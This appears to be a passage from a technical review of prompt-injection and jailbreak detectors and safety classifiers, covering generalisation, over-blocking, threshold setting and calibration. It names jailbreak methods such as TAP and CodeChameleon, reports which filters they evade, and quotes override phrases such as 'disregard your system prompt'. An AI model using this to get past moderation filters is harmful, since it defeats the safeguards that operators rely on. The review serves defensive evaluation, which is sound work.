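When the detector used sentence embeddings, the rule score could change its decision only for prompts with uncertain scores. This raised macro-F1 by 0.01 to 0.03 but did not change how the detector ranked prompts, so recall at 1% stayed the same.

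The rule score could add less to RoBERTa, which already detects many override phrases. On the broad set, adding it raised recall at 1% from 43.6% to 45.6%, or about eight more of the 384 attacks. RoBERTa's recall without the rule score had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across the three divisions, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

The gain was larger on the hard-benign set, where recall at 1% rose from 11.1% to 27.9% when the regression received each component separately. With only the total score, recall fell slightly. Separate components let the regression give, say, a fake system label more weight than a role-play phrase. But ROC-AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.76, because the rules moved some obvious attacks above nearly all the harmless prompts but made the ranking of the others worse. An operator who blocks only the highest scores might accept the lower ROC-AUC, while one who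 sends a broad middle range for review would probably prefer RoBERTa alone.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Three test sets are too few to show how large the drop usually is. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public collections with about 105,000 prompts. Its main detector is a logistic regression on a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model calculates as it processes a prompt. Only operators with access to a model's internals can therefore use it.

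When Fomin mixed all the collections and split them at random, the detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.996 with Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin then tested the detector on each collection in turn after training it on the others, and the combined ROC-AUC fell to 0.912. With three other language models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

The next table gives the detector's accuracy on the six collections that have an official test set. The two columns use different samples from each collection, so small differences between them mean little.

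| Collection | Other prompts from it in training | Whole collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (attacks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (office emails, all harmless) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset (attacks and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

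In the Enron row, a detector trained on these emails wrongly flags 0.8% of them, while one not trained on them flags 17.4%. A company that bought a detector because of the first figure could find that it blocks one in six of the company's own emails.

Style probably accounts for part of the drop. Of the collections Fomin tested, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the collection. A second classifier using the same activations identified which of the 18 collections a prompt came from 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five collections that contain a real mix of attacks and harmless prompts, so single-label collections don't explain the whole drop.

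To reduce the influence of style, Fomin removed the 16 patterns in the activations that best identified a prompt's collection and retrained the detector. Accuracy on left-out collections fell by 1.75 points overall, whereas removing random patterns made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of email injections but fell by 34 on a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools. The same patterns apparently carry information about both source and risk. Six other standard remedies also failed to close the gap, and Fomin does not claim to have proved that style causes it.

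About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, are exact duplicates of prompts in another collection. When one collection is left out of training and used for testing, copies of some of its prompts can remain in the training data, so the results on harmless prompts may be slightly too good.

The training data can also contain attacks similar to those in the test. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. When Fomin left out one at a time, the detector caught 71% of their prompts on average, but it caught 45% when trained on neither. Akinrele and Gowda's broad test has the same problem, because they trained detectors on AdvBench and tested them on HarmBench. Their results show how the detectors handle a new collection of a familiar type of attack, and a new type would probably be harder to detect.

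### Ready-made detectors

Most operators use a detector that someone else trained. Akinrele and Gowda tested the injection scanner from LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit. The scanner runs a DeBERTa model from ProtectAI. On the hard-benign set, it caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and one attack at 5%. Any threshold low enough to catch an attack would have flagged at least four of the 339 harmless prompts. The scanner's macro-F1 was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

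On the Qualifire set, the same scanner had a macro-F1 of 0.72, close to the best result of 0.73, and higher recall than any detector in the table at both 1% and 5%. Someone who tested it only on Qualifire might have chosen it over all of them. Akinrele and Gowda kept their own training data separate from the test sets, but they could not control what data ProtectAI used for training.

Fomin tested the same ProtectAI model at its usual threshold, along with two detectors from Meta. PromptGuard 2 is a small encoder that detects injections and jailbreaks, and LlamaGuard is a larger language model trained to recognise harmful content.

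| Share flagged | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | ProtectAI | Fomin's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 69.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 73.6% | 71.2% |
| Injections hidden in emails, code or tables | 37.3% | 27.4% | 8.0% | 66.7% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100.0% | 15.2% | 100.0% | 79.2% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 6.8% |

ProtectAI's model flags none of the plain harmful requests, which is reasonable for an injection detector and explains why LLM Guard did poorly on the broad set. LlamaGuard catches nearly all harmful requests but few injections. An operator worried about both problems could run the two together, but would get most of the false alarms from both.

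The perfect scores for password extraction may be misleading. Every prompt in that collection comes with the same system prompt, which gives the model a secret password and forbids revealing it. PromptGuard 2 and ProtectAI's model received the whole conversation as text, so they may have flagged this repeated passage rather than what the user wrote. The collection has no harmless conversations with the same system prompt, which would have shown whether this happened.

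Fomin's detector appears to be the best overall, but it flags more harmless prompts than the others. With a stricter threshold that matches PromptGuard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4%, it catches only 20.5% of hidden injections, while PromptGuard 2 catches 37.3%. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's summary that the detector beats PromptGuard 2 on these attacks at equal false-positive rates. It does beat LlamaGuard, by 60.4% to 27.4%, when both flag 3% of harmless prompts.

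Recall alone doesn't show how well a detector works, because a detector can catch most attacks by flagging most prompts. A detector from deepset caught at least 96% of every type of attack in the table, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

### Content filters against jailbreaks

A detector that recognises a harmful request may miss it after an attacker has disguised it. Xin and colleagues tested this with 417 harmful prompts from public benchmarks, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic. The pairing prevents a filter from doing well by reacting to the topic alone, as it could if the harmless prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions. The researchers applied ten published jailbreak methods to the harmful prompts and tested them against seven language models. Six filters checked the prompts, and all except GradSafe also checked the replies.

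The first two columns of figures below are for the original, undisguised prompts. The last two give the share of jailbreak prompts in attacks on GPT-4o that each filter flagged. In TAP, one language model keeps rewriting the request, as in PAIR, and a second discards the versions least likely to work. CodeChameleon turns the request into an encoded programming task.

| Filter | Recall, undisguised | False-positive rate | TAP flagged | CodeChameleon flagged |
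|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 64% | 10% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 63% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (first version) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% | 24% | 100% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% | 79% | 0% |
| OpenAI's o3, asked whether the text is harmful | 99% | 14% | 97% | 97% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak method. Including PromptGuard makes this conclusion look stronger than it is, because PromptGuard flagged every harmless prompt in their test and would therefore catch any attack. This may be because they counted its "injection" label as harmful, whereas Meta intended the tool especially for third-party content, where any instruction can be suspicious. PromptGuard 2 flagged almost no harmless prompts in Fomin's test, so this result does not apply to the newer version.

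Without PromptGuard, the conclusion depends mostly on o3, which recognised most disguised requests but flagged 14% of the harmless ones. It also took about seven seconds per conversation, against 0.03 for LlamaGuard. LlamaGuard has the best balance on undisguised prompts. Because the topics were matched, its 96% recall is fairly convincing evidence that it recognises what a prompt asks for. But it missed more than a third of the TAP prompts and most of the CodeChameleon ones.

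Checking the reply caught many of the attacks that prompt checks missed. LlamaGuard flagged 39% of CodeChameleon prompts and 85% of GPT-4o's replies to them, and 13% got past both checks. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 10% of the prompts and 59% of the replies. An encoding can hide a request from an input filter, but the reply is useful to the attacker only if it contains the harmful material in some readable form.

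The share of prompts that get past both checks overstates the danger, because it includes prompts that failed to produce a harmful answer. For example, Xin and colleagues' automated judge, GPT-4, rated 71% of the CodeChameleon attacks on GPT-4o as successful. But most of the ten methods target the language model and aren't designed to avoid a filter, so an attacker who knew about the filter could probably get past it more often.

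The false-positive rates are also uncertain, because some of the "harmless" labels are debatable. One prompt labelled harmless asks for instructions for remotely accessing a cash machine, which many operators would want a filter to flag. Another asks for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved over the last few decades, which is a history question, but a filter flagged it too.

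## Why are harmless prompts blocked when they contain the same words?

Over-blocking means flagging a harmless prompt because it resembles an attack, such as a question about the history of bombs. Papers on injection detectors call this over-defence. The cause is often the training data. If a word appears mostly in attacks, a classifier can reduce its training errors by treating the word itself as a sign of danger, without learning anything about the sender's intent.

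Suppose a training set contains 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, and the word "jailbreak" appears in 190 of the attacks and 10 of the harmless prompts. A logistic regression that uses only this word gives it the following weight:

ln[(190 × 990) ÷ (810 × 10)] = 3.1

The word therefore multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by 23, which is correct for traffic that resembles the training data. But employees of a company that tests chatbots for security flaws may often use the word in harmless prompts, and the classifier will overestimate the risk of each of those prompts.

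Shire and Kim's TF-IDF detector gave "tool", "internal", "disregard", "system" and "guidelines" weights between 5 and 6, among the highest in its vocabulary. It also gave high scores to two requests from people trying to protect a chatbot. A request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky in a legal research tool scored 0.72. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists role-hijacking scored 0.85, although it quoted no attack.

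The problem also affects people who write about subjects other than security. The same detector flagged 25% of harmless legal texts from European Court of Human Rights cases, but no harmless medical texts. Shire and Kim don't trace the legal errors to particular words, but "guidelines", "directives" and "internal" all have high weights and are common in legal writing.

Larger networks have no such list of word weights, so in *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) studied safety classifiers by revealing each prompt a tenth at a time, from left to right, and recording how the score changed. Many classifiers jumped from a low score to near certainty when a short, suspicious fragment appeared. In one example, the fragment was "credit card details", and moving it elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the verdict.

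A sudden jump in the score can be correct. The last word of "How do I kill a process?" makes its meaning clear, so the score should change sharply there. The reversal is better evidence of a shortcut, because a classifier that judged the request by its meaning should not depend so heavily on where one phrase appears.

### Two tests for over-blocking

Röttger and colleagues published XSTest in 2024 to find out whether language models refuse harmless prompts because they contain alarming words. The test also includes harmful prompts, so a model cannot do well by answering everything. Researchers now use it to test prompt classifiers too.

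A classifier that does well on XSTest may still do poorly on similar prompts from other sources. Lek and colleagues also used PHTest, a larger set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The table gives their results for five classifiers.

| Classifier | F1 on XSTest | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 94.6% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90.8% | 19.8% |
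| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.4% | 5.2% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 85.5% | 26.7% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 41.2% | 2.0% |

WildGuard has the best F1 on XSTest of the classifiers Lek and colleagues tested, but it flags almost a quarter of the harmless prompts in PHTest. ShieldGemma flags very few of those prompts, but its low F1 on XSTest suggests that it flags very few prompts of any kind.

XSTest has also been public long enough for developers to train on it. The training data for HaloGuard, a classifier released in July 2026, includes about 21,000 records that come from XSTest, so XSTest is no longer an out-of-distribution test for that model.

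NotInject, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025 with a detector called PIGuard, is a similar test for injection detectors. It contains 339 harmless prompts that a language model wrote around words typical of injections. A third of the prompts contain one of these trigger words, a third contain two, and a third contain three. Every flag is a false positive, so the test can measure whether errors become more common as the number of trigger words increases.

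Lek and colleagues ran eight safety classifiers on these prompts. Each group has 113 prompts, and the number flagged is in brackets.

| Classifier | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% (2) | 5.31% (6) | 10.62% (12) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% (0) | 0.88% (1) | 3.54% (4) |
| WildGuard | 0.88% (1) | 0.88% (1) | 2.65% (3) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 2.65% (3) |
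| NemoGuard | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 1.77% (2) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0.88% (1) |
| ShieldGemma | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

The pattern is what we would expect if each trigger word added to the score, so that one word was rarely enough to cross the threshold but three sometimes were. If the number of trigger words made no difference, a split at least as uneven as Granite's 2 to 12, in the same direction, would occur less than 1% of the time. Qwen3Guard's increase from zero to four is weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce it about 6% of the time. But no classifier in the table flagged fewer prompts with three trigger words than with one.

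These rates look low partly because most of the classifiers detect harmful content rather than injections. A classifier that ignores injections would flag nothing in NotInject, and Lek and colleagues did not also test how many real injections each classifier caught. The prompts may also be too easy. According to Shire and Kim, NotInject's creators warn that it may underestimate over-blocking on realistic prompts from varied subject areas.

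### Harmless prompts from real conversations

Shire and Kim built *PIDS-Bench* partly to fill that gap. The benchmark has a main collection of 35,000 prompts for training, validation and testing, and five extra sets that each test a particular weakness. The extra sets cover disguised attacks and text from specialised fields, among other things. To keep near-copies out of the test, they put every rewritten version of a prompt in the same part of the main collection.

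One of the extra sets contains 1,472 hard-benign prompts, which are harmless but have the words or structure typical of attacks. They come from two kinds of source:

- Shire and Kim selected 872 prompts from three public collections of instructions and conversations. About three quarters come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a record of real conversations with chatbots. They chose prompts by topic, such as security, system prompts or the behaviour of language models, and not because a detector had flagged them.
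- The other 600 are prompts written specially for the benchmark. They fall into eight equal groups, including security education, analysis of attacks, technical documentation, harmless role-play and harmless direct commands.

The labels seem reliable enough. Shire checked a sample of 200 prompts and found three that were not clearly harmless. A second annotator, who did not know the original labels or the detectors' results, agreed on 199 of the 200. Both annotators worked on the project, but even if they missed several wrong labels, these could not explain error rates of 30% or more.

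The table gives results at a threshold of 0.5 for the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained, followed by four ready-made ones, which they used with the default settings.

| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Public hard-benign prompts flagged | Specially written ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
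| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

DeBERTa has the highest F1, but it flags almost a third of the harmless prompts from public collections, compared with 1.2% of those in the ordinary test. Someone who saw only the ordinary results would not know that security staff or developers writing system prompts might find the product almost unusable.

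These figures do not predict how often a deployed detector would make mistakes, because Shire and Kim chose difficult prompts and most users seldom write anything similar. If 2% of a company's harmless prompts resembled the public ones and the rest resembled the ordinary test, DeBERTa would flag about 1.8% of the company's harmless prompts. If half resembled the public ones, as they might at a cybersecurity company, it would flag about 16%.

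Many of the errors are also made with high confidence. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the hard-benign prompts a score of at least 0.9, so a slightly higher threshold would not let them through. Shire and Kim found no threshold that solved the problem.

The keyword detector flagged 23% of the hard-benign prompts but only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test, so it was over six times as likely to flag a prompt discussing injections as one attempting an injection. People who explain an attack often quote its best-known phrases, while most of the attackers in this collection used other words.

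Shire and Kim argue that over-blocking comes from training specifically on injections, because general safety classifiers flagged fewer hard-benign prompts than the detectors Shire and Kim had trained. But ProtectAI's model, which is also an injection detector, flagged a smaller share of the public prompts than either PromptGuard 2 or Llama Guard. It also caught 86% of attacks in the ordinary test, compared with 37% for PromptGuard 2 and 42% for Llama Guard. Training on injections evidently doesn't have to cause severe over-blocking on real prompts, and the choice of harmless training examples may matter more.

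### Putting the same word on both sides

A classifier may treat a word as dangerous because few of the harmless prompts it was trained on contain it. The obvious remedy is to add more that do. In the "jailbreak" example, an engineer could write a matching harmless prompt for each of the 190 attacks that contain the word. Harmless prompts with the word would rise from 10 to 200, and its weight would fall from 3.1 to 0.15. The word would then multiply the odds of an attack by only 1.16, so the classifier would have to rely on the rest of the prompt.

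*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences, describes a classifier that applies this idea on a large scale. The developers first wrote policies with 2,940 narrow subcategories, which cover both harmful and legitimate requests. For each type of harmful request, they recorded the words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate uses most likely to be confused with it. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation and fire science education.

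A language model then wrote pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair have the same topic and, where possible, the same sensitive words, but only one asks for help causing harm. The other approaches the topic from one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism, medicine or crime detection. To keep the harmless prompts realistic, the developers tied them to real laws, court cases, agencies or events, which they checked with a search tool.

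The developers also added instruction patterns, such as role-play frames, claims of authority and code blocks, to both harmful and harmless prompts. Otherwise the classifier could have switched from relying on words like "accelerant" to relying on phrases like "pretend you are". They kept both prompts in each pair, and all versions of them, in the same part of the data, so that the training set contained no counterpart or variant of a test prompt.

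A classifier can learn to treat a harmless feature as a sign of danger if the feature appears only in the harmful training prompts. The developers of HaloGuard had translated the harmful prompts for an early version into other languages but left the harmless ones in English. The classifier learned to associate non-Latin script with danger, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe, although the sentence has no sensitive term or suspicious instruction. The developers fixed this by translating both prompts in each pair.

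The final training collection in *HaloGuard 1.0* has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 48% are harmless prompts close to a particular type of harm and 17% are everyday harmless prompts. The paper separates the two harmless groups because they address different errors. A question about detecting accelerants helps the classifier distinguish arson from fire investigation, but does little to stop it from flagging an ordinary request that has an aggressive tone or unusual formatting.

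Across seven benchmarks, the smaller of the two HaloGuard models had an average false-positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. For the larger model, the abstract gives a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while the table of results gives 4.7%. If the table is right, the larger model catches more harmful prompts but flags slightly more harmless ones.

These are the developers' own results, and some of the tests are not fully independent of the training data. The developers used prompts from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and both versions of Aegis as style examples, and test portions of the same four collections are among the seven benchmarks. The larger model's biggest leads in F1 over its best competitor were on ToxicChat (8.9 points) and WildGuard (7.3 points). It also led by 6.4 points on OpenAI's moderation set, which is not among the listed sources of the training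 data, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. But the scores reflect everything the developers did, including the translations and the amount of data, so they don't isolate the effect of the pairs.

PIGuard addresses the same shortcut at the level of individual words. According to Shire and Kim, Li and colleagues blamed over-blocking on words that a detector had learned to associate with injections, and proposed a token-level change to training. This training change suits the errors that NotInject measures, since its prompts contain known trigger words. It is less clear whether it would help with errors caused by the structure of a whole prompt.

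### Changing the task instead of the examples

Lek and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by changing what the classifier predicts. Most classifiers read a prompt and predict one label. Theirs, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in the prompt and measures how well it can predict them, first on the assumption that the prompt is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe:

score = log P(words | unsafe) − log P(words | safe)

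A positive score means the prompt looks more like the unsafe prompts in the training data. By default, LLaDA-Guard hides 15% of the tokens at a time and averages the result over three random selections. Having to predict ordinary words as well as suspicious ones during training is meant to make the classifier account for the whole prompt.

LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the NotInject prompts and 12% of the harmless prompts in PHTest. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged more of the harmless PHTest prompts, while Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%. LLaDA-Guard's average F1 across six other tests was 84.9%, almost the same as WildGuard's 84.8%, so it did not reduce over-blocking simply by letting more attacks through.

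It is less clear whether the scoring method caused the improvement. When Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict a label directly, as usual, its F1 on XSTest was 88.6%, nearly the same as the scoring method's 88.8%. They did not report this comparison for PHTest or NotInject. The scoring method helped more on tests where the classifier had to judge a chatbot's reply as well as the prompt.

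### When the added examples don't help

Shire and Kim tested whether extra harmless examples could fix the over-blocking they had found. They added 419 specially written harmless prompts with security-related wording to the training data, checked that none of them appeared in any test set, and retrained DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They repeated each training run five times with different random starting points. The table shows the average share of hard-benign prompts flagged before and after retraining.

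| Detector | Source of hard-benign prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Specially written | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | Public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Specially written | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | Public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

Over-blocking on the specially written prompts almost disappeared. DeBERTa did not improve on prompts from public collections. DistilBERT flagged fewer of them, but its results varied so much between training runs that the improvement could be due to chance.

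Using more of the same examples didn't help either. Shire and Kim tried sets of 100, 200, 300 and 419, and the rate on public prompts showed no downward trend. After retraining, F1 stayed the same on the ordinary test but fell on text from specialised fields, from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTa and from 0.889 to 0.862 for DistilBERT.

The detectors probably learned to recognise the style of the added prompts. The added prompts resemble the specially written test prompts, so a detector could stop flagging both without learning the general difference between discussing an attack and attempting one. If so, a developer who writes a few hundred harmless examples, trains on most of them and tests on the rest could conclude that the problem is solved even though real users would notice no change.

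Pairing may reduce this risk but does not remove it. If all the harmless prompts in the pairs sound like a careful researcher and all the attacks sound like a criminal, a classifier can rely on tone instead of the sensitive word. HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent this by basing the style of both prompts in each pair on real messages. Their average scores do not show how well this works on prompts like the public ones in *PIDS-Bench*.

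Shire and Kim did not test the most direct alternative, adding harmless prompts from the same kinds of public sources as the test prompts. An operator could do something similar by collecting prompts that its detector wrongly flagged, having staff confirm that they are harmless, and retraining on some of them. The rest, preferably from different users, would test the detector much better than prompts written by the development team.

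### Errors that don't depend on a trigger word

Harmless prompts about security are much more likely to be flagged if they also have an explicit instruction pattern, such as giving the model a persona, setting up a fictional situation or ordering it to run something. Shire and Kim marked which of the public hard-benign prompts had such a pattern. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the prompts with a pattern and 25% of those without one, while DistilBERT flagged 70% and 41%.

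But these figures also imply that only about a fifth of the prompts had such a pattern, so most of the false alarms came from prompts without one. The rate also varied by source. DeBERTa flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18% of those from OpenAssistant and 5% of those from Dolly. Its harmless training data included rewritten prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but none from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The detector may flag some prompts partly because their writing is unlike its training data, which would also help explain why the extra examples helped so little with the public prompts. But the collections also differ in subject and phrasing, and a small difference by source remained when Shire and Kim controlled for instruction patterns.

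Formatting can have an even larger effect. Shire and Kim put 333 harmless prompts from the hard-benign set inside JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. DeBERTa flagged 72% of them, compared with 38% of the full, unmodified hard-benign set. When they instead added an opening that resembled a system prompt, it flagged 92%. An application that wraps users' messages in JSON could therefore cause false alarms that have little to do with what users typed. Operators should test a detector on text in the exact format it will receive.

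Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, studied the role of words in a related task, the moderation of online comments. They asked GPT-4o whether comments were toxic, using only comments that human annotators had not marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. About half of the comments it wrongly flagged contained no offensive term, according to GPT-4o-mini.

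About 12,000 comments contained offensive terms and about 66,000 did not. If each group produced half of the false positives, a comment with an offensive term was roughly five times as likely to be wrongly flagged. But eliminating every false positive that involved such a term would still leave about half of the total.

Some of the remaining errors are debatable. The GPT models that Wang and colleagues tested flagged "Can you read?" and "I hope you have no children in school", neither of which contains an offensive word. Both could easily be insults. The models received only the comment, without the surrounding conversation, and may have inferred a more hostile exchange than the annotators did.

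Wang and colleagues suspected that the models associate certain topics with toxicity, so they placed a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments, saying that it came from a discussion about a given topic. Compared with a neutral introduction, mentioning politics raised the false-positive rate by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. The topic can therefore change a model's verdict, but the effect is far too small to explain half of the errors.

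The finding that half of the false positives had no offensive term applies only to GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues compared false-positive rates for eleven models, the newest from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation. All eleven flagged harmless comments with offensive terms more often than harmless comments without them, and larger models generally made fewer mistakes than smaller ones from the same group. GPT-5 appears only in one example about whether models reveal their reasoning, so the study has no error rates for it or any later model.

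## Where should the blocking threshold be set?

The right threshold depends on how rare attacks are. This is hard to see in most test sets because about half of their prompts are attacks. Suppose a chatbot receives one million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones.

| False-positive rate | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
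|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, eleven out of every twelve flags would be wrong. If a person spent a minute checking each flag, a million prompts would mean about 180 hours of work. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the share of attacks in the traffic.

Shire and Kim did the same calculation for their DeBERTa detector. Its precision would be 89% if one prompt in ten were an attack, 43% if one in a hundred were, and 7% if one in a thousand were. Over the same range, DistilBERT's precision would fall from 81% to 4%.

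Recall is 90% in both rows of the table, but a stricter threshold normally lets more attacks through. An operator therefore has to decide how many attacks it is willing to miss to avoid a given number of false alarms.

### Maximising F1 or fixing a false-positive budget

Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data. Shire and Kim tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002, and Akinrele and Gowda did a similar search using macro-F1. The search is easy to automate, but F1 depends on the share of attacks in the validation set. The invented example below compares two thresholds for the same classifier.

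| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 if half the prompts are attacks | F1 if one in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Higher | 80% | 0.1% | 0.89 | 0.57 |

On a balanced validation set, the operator would choose the lower threshold. In live traffic, that threshold would produce about 20,000 false alarms per million prompts instead of 1,000. An operator who wants to use F1 should at least reweight the validation prompts to match the expected share of attacks.

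An operator can instead decide what share of harmless prompts it is willing to flag and set the threshold to match. If that share is 0.1%, it scores a large sample of harmless prompts and sets the threshold just below the highest-scoring 0.1%. It needs attack prompts only to measure recall at that threshold.

Lek and colleagues justify LLaDA-Guard's score with a theoretical argument for this method. If a score were the true ratio of a text's probability among unsafe prompts to its probability among safe ones, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test with the same false-positive rate would catch more attacks. LLaDA-Guard only estimates this ratio, so the guarantee doesn't apply to its actual results.

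Setting a threshold for a very low false-positive rate requires many harmless prompts. If the target is 0.1%, only ten of 10,000 harmless prompts would score above the threshold, and by chance the real rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The operator also can't assume that its ordinary traffic is harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, attacks could make up most of the highest-scoring 0.1%, and the threshold would end up far too high. Someone has to check the top-scoring prompts and remove the attacks before the threshold is set.

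### Weighing the cost of each error

A false-positive budget doesn't account for the damage a missed attack would do. If the operator can roughly estimate the harm from each false positive and each missed attack, it can calculate the threshold directly.

Let p be the probability that a prompt is an attack, C_fp the cost of blocking a harmless prompt, and C_fn the cost of missing an attack. Blocking the prompt is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_fp. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is an attack, so the expected cost of that is p × C_fn. Blocking is cheaper when:

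p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C_fp + C_fn) > C_fp, so the operator should block when:

p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

Suppose a wrong block costs $2 in support time and annoyed customers, and a missed attack costs $98 on average. The threshold is then 2 ÷ (2 + 98), or 2%. If a prompt has a 5% chance of being an attack, blocking it costs $1.90 on average and letting it through costs $4.90, so the operator should block it even though it is probably harmless.

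If a wrong block is as bad as a missed attack, the formula gives a threshold of 50%. An operator that uses a calibrated classifier at that threshold is therefore implicitly treating the two errors as equally bad.

At the same costs, low precision can be acceptable. In the opening example, a false-positive rate of 1% with 90% recall costs $29,780 per million prompts, and 8% of the flags are correct. If cutting the rate to 0.1% reduced recall to 70%, 41% of the flags would be correct, but the total would rise to $31,398. Having no classifier would cost $98,000.

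The cost of a miss should reflect what happens after the prompt gets through. If the chatbot refused three quarters of the attacks that reached it, the average cost of a miss would fall from $98 to $24.50, and the threshold would rise to 7.5%. The cost also varies by subject, so an operator might use a much lower threshold for prompts about weapons than for prompts about spam.

These dollar figures are guesses, and the cost of a rare disaster is especially hard to estimate. But any threshold implies a ratio between the two costs. Calculating that ratio lets the operator check whether it is reasonable.

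### When is a score a probability?

The cost formula works only if p is a real probability. Classifiers often return a number between 0 and 1 that isn't one, sometimes because attacks were far more common in the training data than they are in live traffic.

If attacks and harmless prompts look the same in both places and only their proportions differ, the operator can correct the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small, fast decision models, describes this correction as a shift in the log-odds. Put in terms of odds, where the odds of an event are p ÷ (1 − p), it is:

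corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of an attack in live traffic ÷ odds of an attack in training)

The table applies the formula to a classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts and used on traffic where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack.

| Score | Corrected probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

With the costs above, the operator should block prompts whose corrected probability of being an attack is at least 2%, which corresponds to a score of 0.953. Blocking at a score of 0.02 would be a serious mistake because it would also stop prompts that are much less likely than average to be attacks.

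The correction also assumes that the original scores were calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, out of all the prompts it labels with 80% confidence, it should label 80% correctly. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence and then average the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

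ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and gets 85% of them right. It makes another 400 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 65% right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

Many safety classifiers are language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe". Comparing the scores a model gives these two words before it answers produces a probability. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to nine guard models, six of which could classify prompts. Average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. Most predictions from these two models had a confidence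 above 90%, but they were wrong more often than that confidence implied.

Calibration also varied a lot between test sets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one collection of prompts and 33.8% on another. On a set of jailbreak prompts, it had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%, so a classifier can choose the right label most of the time and still give misleading probabilities.

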